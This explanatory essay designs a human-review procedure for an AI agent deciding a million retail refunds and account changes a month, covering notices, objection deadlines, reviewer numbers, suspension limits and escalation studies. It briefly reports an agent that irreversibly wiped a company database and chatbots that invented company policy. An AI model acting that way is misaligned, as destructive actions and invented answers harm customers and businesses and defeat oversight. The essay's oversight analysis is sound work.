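Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent handle a million refund requests and account changes a month. One customer has returned a jacket and wants her 60 euros back. The agent refuses because the warehouse has no record of the parcel, although she has a receipt from the post office. The retailer wants a human to correct such mistakes, but it cannot pay people to check a million decisions every month.

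This procedure is inferred from how courts, agencies and companies have handled contested decisions, and it is untested as a whole. For the arithmetic, we assume that each month the agent grants 700,000 refunds in full and refuses or reduces another 150,000. It also makes 140,000 account changes requested by customers, such as a new delivery address, and decides in 10,000 cases to close an account or withdraw a credit.

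### Decisions that can stand on silence

The refused refund suits an objection procedure because the customer knows she posted the jacket, she will miss the 60 euros, and the retailer can still pay her later. A change of delivery address also suits one, as long as the retailer can reverse it.

A person should approve the 10,000 closures and withdrawals before they take effect, because the agent may be acting on a suspicion that the customer doesn't know about. German law similarly excludes some claims from the payment-order procedure because the debtor is unlikely to recognise the problem or receive the letter.

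Britain's tax authority, HMRC, wrongly stopped child benefit for about 23,000 families because data falsely showed they had emigrated, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact*. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll tax records because it lacked experienced staff. The National Audit Office still thought HMRC was right to look for new methods, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

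Irreversible actions also need approval beforehand. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes an agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to object.

These exceptions cost money. One reviewer working 150 hours a month at 20 minutes a case handles 450 cases, so approving 10,000 decisions a month takes about 22 reviewers. Simple exclusion rules can also miss their target, as Poland's three-year limit on old debts does.

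Customers' silence is no evidence that the 700,000 granted refunds are correct, because a customer who receives 60 euros too much has no reason to object. The retailer has to find these errors itself.

### The notice

The retailer should notify the customer through the channel she used for her request, and by text message if she doesn't open the first notice. If the agent has changed an email address, the retailer must also send a notice to the old one, because otherwise a thief who has taken over the account would receive the only warning.

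A fixed template is safer than letting the agent write the notice. Courts have held companies responsible for chatbot answers that sounded like company policy but were invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), so an improvised reason could also bind the retailer. For the jacket, the template might produce this text:

> We have refused your refund of €60 because our warehouse has no record of your parcel. No person has checked this decision. If you disagree, you can press "Object" by 1 July. Objecting is free, and you do not have to give a reason. A member of staff will then examine your case.

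German payment orders contain a similar warning that the court has not examined the claim. The EU rules at issue in *Collect Inkasso and Others* (2018), a case about Estonian debtors, provide a model for stating the deadline and the place to object. They required the notice to debtors to name the institution that receives objections and any time limit. The stated reason addresses a problem identified in *Profi Credit Polska*, where the Court of Justice listed the thin information in creditors' applications among the reasons consumers do not object.

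A clear notice may also create more work, as the Bundesregierung found with its official forms. Those forms warn against careless objections, but the retailer has less need for such a warning because its customer does not risk having to pay for a trial.

### Thirty days to object, free of charge

The agent should pay granted refunds and make requested changes immediately. Only closures and withdrawals need a delay, so that the customer can object before she loses anything. She gets 30 days to object, with a reminder after two weeks that gives her a second chance to react, as the German enforcement order does.

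Thirty days may be more than necessary, because the two-week limit that the Court of Justice criticised in *Profi Credit Polska* applied to an objection with arguments and evidence. But a longer period does little harm to a retailer that has refused a refund, because the retailer keeps the money in the meantime.

Objecting should cost the customer nothing. In the same case, the Court considered the borrower's fee, three times the lender's, enough in itself to deter consumers from objecting. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) 1896/2006* (2015) defends automated payment orders on the ground that easy objections help protect the defendant's rights.

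Shavell's theory of appeals gives a reason against making objections free, because people who know the decision is right may then object too. If a reviewer costs 30 euros an hour, each 20-minute review costs 10 euros. To deter such objections, a warning followed by temporary exclusion, as the Digital Services Act allows, seems better than a fee.

### What an objection stops

An objection should suspend a closure or withdrawal until a reviewer confirms the decision, much as an early objection stops a German payment order. It should not release a refused refund, because then anyone could get money just by objecting.

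Blocks on accounts that someone may have hijacked should also stay in place after an objection, with human review within a day, because a thief could otherwise regain access by objecting. German creditors may likewise continue enforcement after a debtor objects in the second period.

The retailer needs a deadline too. If no reviewer has decided within 30 days, the customer should win, because otherwise the retailer would benefit from a long queue. Spanish claimants with larger claims can likewise lose their case by missing the deadline after an objection, and online platforms have lost disputes by failing to supply the deleted post.

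### The reviewer

The reviewer needs the authority to pay the refund and should not work for the team that runs the agent. After Germany's 1977 reform, contested payment orders went to the court where the defendant lived, which was often not the court that had issued the order.

In the jacket case, the reviewer sees the customer's request, her postal receipt and the warehouse data, and records a provisional answer before seeing the agent's reasoning. A German trial also starts afresh after an objection. But reviewers who decide first may be less willing to consult a colleague, as the veterinary radiologists were.

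From 1 January 2027, a new Californian law will give businesses with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to connect a customer with a human or book a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $5,000. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) describes the duty as a good-faith effort.

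During the debate over the bill, CalChamber (2026), a business association, asked legislators to clarify whether the live representative had to be able to resolve the problem. The retailer's customer needs one who can. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the bill, which had a five-minute limit, as too rigid. Call-backs partly answer this criticism because they let a company move work out of its busiest hours.

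### Objections after the deadline

As in *eco cosmetics*, the objection period should not begin if the retailer can't show that its notice arrived. A customer who was too ill to respond should get another two weeks after she recovers, as a German defendant would.

One argument against a broader remedy is that decisions must become final at some point. The European Commission's report mentions a case in which the defendant's representative carelessly missed the deadline, and the Court of Justice held that this did not justify reopening the order.

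Few people use late remedies, so the retailer should not rely on them. When a reviewer finds an error that could affect other customers, the retailer should search for all similar decisions and correct them without waiting for objections.

### How many reviewers the retailer needs

The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on the objection rate. The last column of the table shows how many uncontested decisions could still be wrong if the retailer checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no error.

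| Objection rate | Objections a month | Hours of review | Reviewers | Possible uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 10,000 | 67 | 970 |
| 7% | 70,000 | 23,333 | 156 | 930 |
| 14% | 140,000 | 46,667 | 311 | 860 |

These rates roughly match the Polish, German and English court figures, in that order. The European Commission reports a higher rate for European payment orders in France and Germany, where defendants opposed around 16 per cent. At that rate, the AI system would need 356 reviewers.

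But court claims all demand something from the defendant, whereas most of the agent's decisions give customers what they want. If only customers whose refund was refused or reduced object, 30,000 objections would already require one in five of them to object. At the 11.5 per cent appeal rate for treatment refusals in Medicare Advantage, there would be 17,250 objections, enough work for 38 reviewers. The retailer should therefore start by applying the procedure to a small share of its decisions and measure its own objection rate, instead of hiring reviewers based on court statistics.

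### When objections double

With 67 reviewers, the retailer can handle 30,150 objections a month, only 150 more than it expects. If one busy month brings 33,000, the backlog will take 19 normal months to clear. Eighty reviewers could handle that month's objections without a backlog.

If objections double to 60,000 a month, perhaps because of a software fault or a clearer notice, the queue for 67 reviewers grows by 29,850 cases a month. After three months it contains 89,550 cases, and a new objection waits about three months. Doubling the staff to 134 at that point would barely shrink the queue, because the reviewers would clear only 300 more cases a month than arrive. To clear the queue within six months, the retailer would need about 167 reviewers.

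Such a delay is expensive because customers win after 30 days. If each of the 29,850 cases concerns 60 euros and half of the customers were owed the money anyway, the retailer pays out almost 900,000 euros a month that it does not owe. Another 67 reviewers at 30 euros an hour would cost about 300,000 euros a month.

Managers may prefer to cut the time per review to ten minutes. The same 67 people could then handle 60,300 cases, and the queue would stop growing. But hurried reviewers may confirm more wrong decisions. HMRC removed a check when experienced staff were scarce, which illustrates how easily a staff shortage can lead to errors.

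### Checking 3,000 uncontested decisions

Checking a sample of 3,000 uncontested decisions takes another seven reviewers. At the 3 per cent objection rate, 970,000 decisions are uncontested, and up to 970 of them could be wrong even if the sample contains no error. More than two thirds of a purely random sample would be granted refunds, so all 970 errors could be wrongly refused refunds.

The retailer can do better by drawing 2,000 files from the refusals. If all 30,000 objections concern refusals, 120,000 refusals remain uncontested, and if the sample contains no errors, at most about 180 of them should be wrong. The other 1,000 files then cover the remaining 850,000 decisions, of which up to 2,550 could be wrong even if that sample is also error-free. Most of these 850,000 decisions are granted refunds, so the retailer will be less sure how often it overpays customers but more sure how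 often it underpays them.

The agent's file on the jacket lacks the postal receipt, so the retailer should also ask some of the silent customers whether they agree with the decision. This will take longer than 20 minutes a case.

### When to suspend the agent

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, uses refunds as one of its examples. Under the guidance, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review an agent's exchanges with customers, and the business should act quickly on any problem it finds. The business is as responsible for the agent as for an employee, and breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the guidance sets no figure at which a business has to stop the agent.

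The retailer could sort its decisions into 200 groups by product and reason, and suspend the agent in a single group when something goes wrong. These limits are suggestions:

| Warning sign | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate | 15 points above the group's average for the last three months | People decide new cases in that group |
| Errors among sampled refusals | 10 in 2,000 | People decide all refusals until the retailer finds the cause |
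| Similar objections | 20 in one group in one day | People decide new cases, and the retailer rechecks old ones |
| Very few objections | Less than half the usual rate | No refusal becomes final until the retailer has tested its notices |

The limits have to allow for chance. If a group has 150 objections a month and an average overturn rate of about 17 per cent, its monthly rate will normally stay within about six percentage points of that average, so a jump of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A random sample of 2,000 uncontested refusals will contain ten or more errors about once in 20,000 samples if 0.1 per cent of such refusals are wrong, and fewer than ten about once in 200 samples if 1 per cent are wrong.

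On an average day, each group receives five objections. If customers object independently of one another, one of the 200 groups would receive 20 or more in a day about once in 40 years. Sales and holidays will cause more false alarms than that, but checking the affected group takes little work. The retailer should also recheck uncontested decisions in case they share the same mistake, as the British rail convictions did.

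A sudden fall in objections can mean that customers are not receiving the notice, as happened to many people in Michigan. A faulty email system could cut objections from 30,000 to 12,000, and the retailer would then seem to need 40 fewer reviewers. Before it treats silence as consent, the retailer should telephone a few hundred customers to find out whether they received the notice.

Suspending one group at a time keeps the work manageable. An average group has about 750 refusals a month, which two reviewers could decide, while all 150,000 refusals would require 333 reviewers. For a wider suspension, the retailer needs a fallback, such as paying all refunds below 60 euros and letting the larger ones wait. The agent should resume only after handling 300 new test cases without an error, which would suggest an error rate of at most about 1 per cent.

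### Approving every decision

Suppose the agent makes more errors than usual one month, and 10,000 of its million decisions are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers overturn 80 per cent of the wrong decisions they see and 5 per cent of the right ones, that customers contest half of the wrong decisions, and that 40 per cent of the wrong decisions are among the 30,000 about which the agent is least confident. The table compares ways of finding the wrong decisions.

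| Method | Reviews | Reviewers | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Approval of every decision | 1,000,000 | 2,222 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 51,500 |
| Low confidence | 30,000 | 67 | 3,200 | 1,300 | 8,100 |
| Objections | 30,000 | 67 | 4,000 | 1,250 | 7,250 |
| Low confidence and objections | 57,300 | 127 | 5,600 | 2,500 | 6,900 |

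Reviewing every decision does the most harm, because reviewers see 99 right decisions for every wrong one. To correct more errors than they introduce, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the right decisions. But some errors are more serious than others. A reviewer who wrongly grants a refund costs the retailer 60 euros, while a wrongly closed account may cost the customer much more.

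The retailer could also have people glance at each decision for ten seconds, which would take only 19 reviewers. If they noticed wrong decisions as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers noticed dangerous commands, they would catch 1,360 of the 10,000. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's authorities have also warned of automation bias. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the country's framework asks organisations to define significant checkpoints for human approval. Having people approve the 10,000 closures and withdrawals fits that advice.

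### Escalating when the agent is unsure

The result for low confidence depends heavily on the assumed 40 per cent. If the agent's confidence were no better than chance, the 30,000 reviews would correct 240 errors and create almost 1,500 new ones.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested when eight language models hand a decision to a human. The tasks included approving loans and moderating comments, and the prompts usually stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. All the models escalated less as this accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half of their decisions varied widely. It was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and about 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

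For the retailer, a review costs 10 euros and a wrong refusal perhaps 60, so the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 83 per cent. GPT-5-mini would have escalated too rarely and GPT-5-nano too often. The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and case type.

When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review and gave it more time to reason, the share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent. After further training, another model decided correctly almost 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included the accuracy figure, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it didn't. Real refund requests don't include that figure, so the retailer would have to supply one from its own audits.

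How the agent's confidence is measured also matters. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that hands uncertain cases to a human. The confidence the model stated in words or numbers was off by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for the probabilities it internally assigned to the available options. But in a different kind of agent, *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) found an average gap of about 61 points for the raw probability of the chosen action. Almost every case looked uncertain, whether or not the agent succeeded.

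*LoMASA* also passed uncertain cases to a larger model before involving a human. On the full test set, the larger model settled only 1.5 per cent of the decisions to commit to an action and mostly added delay. The retailer could probably skip this stage and send doubtful cases straight to a person.

The cost of an error is another weak point. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which proposes an escalation rule for content moderation, estimates that cost from the business lost when customers leave. By that measure, a wrong refusal costs nothing if the customer accepts it and keeps shopping. The retailer would then escalate least where customers are most likely to stay silent. It can avoid this by counting the customer's 60 euros as a cost.

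Suppliers may have a financial reason to avoid escalation. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS. This saves the retailer money on difficult cases, but a supplier paid this way earns more when its AI agent keeps a case. The retailer should therefore set the escalation threshold itself.

Confidence scores are most useful for the granted refunds, where customers have no reason to report an overpayment. If the retailer reviews the 10,000 least certain of these, it needs 22 more reviewers. That brings the total to 131, including 80 for objections, 22 for closures and withdrawals, and seven for the random sample.
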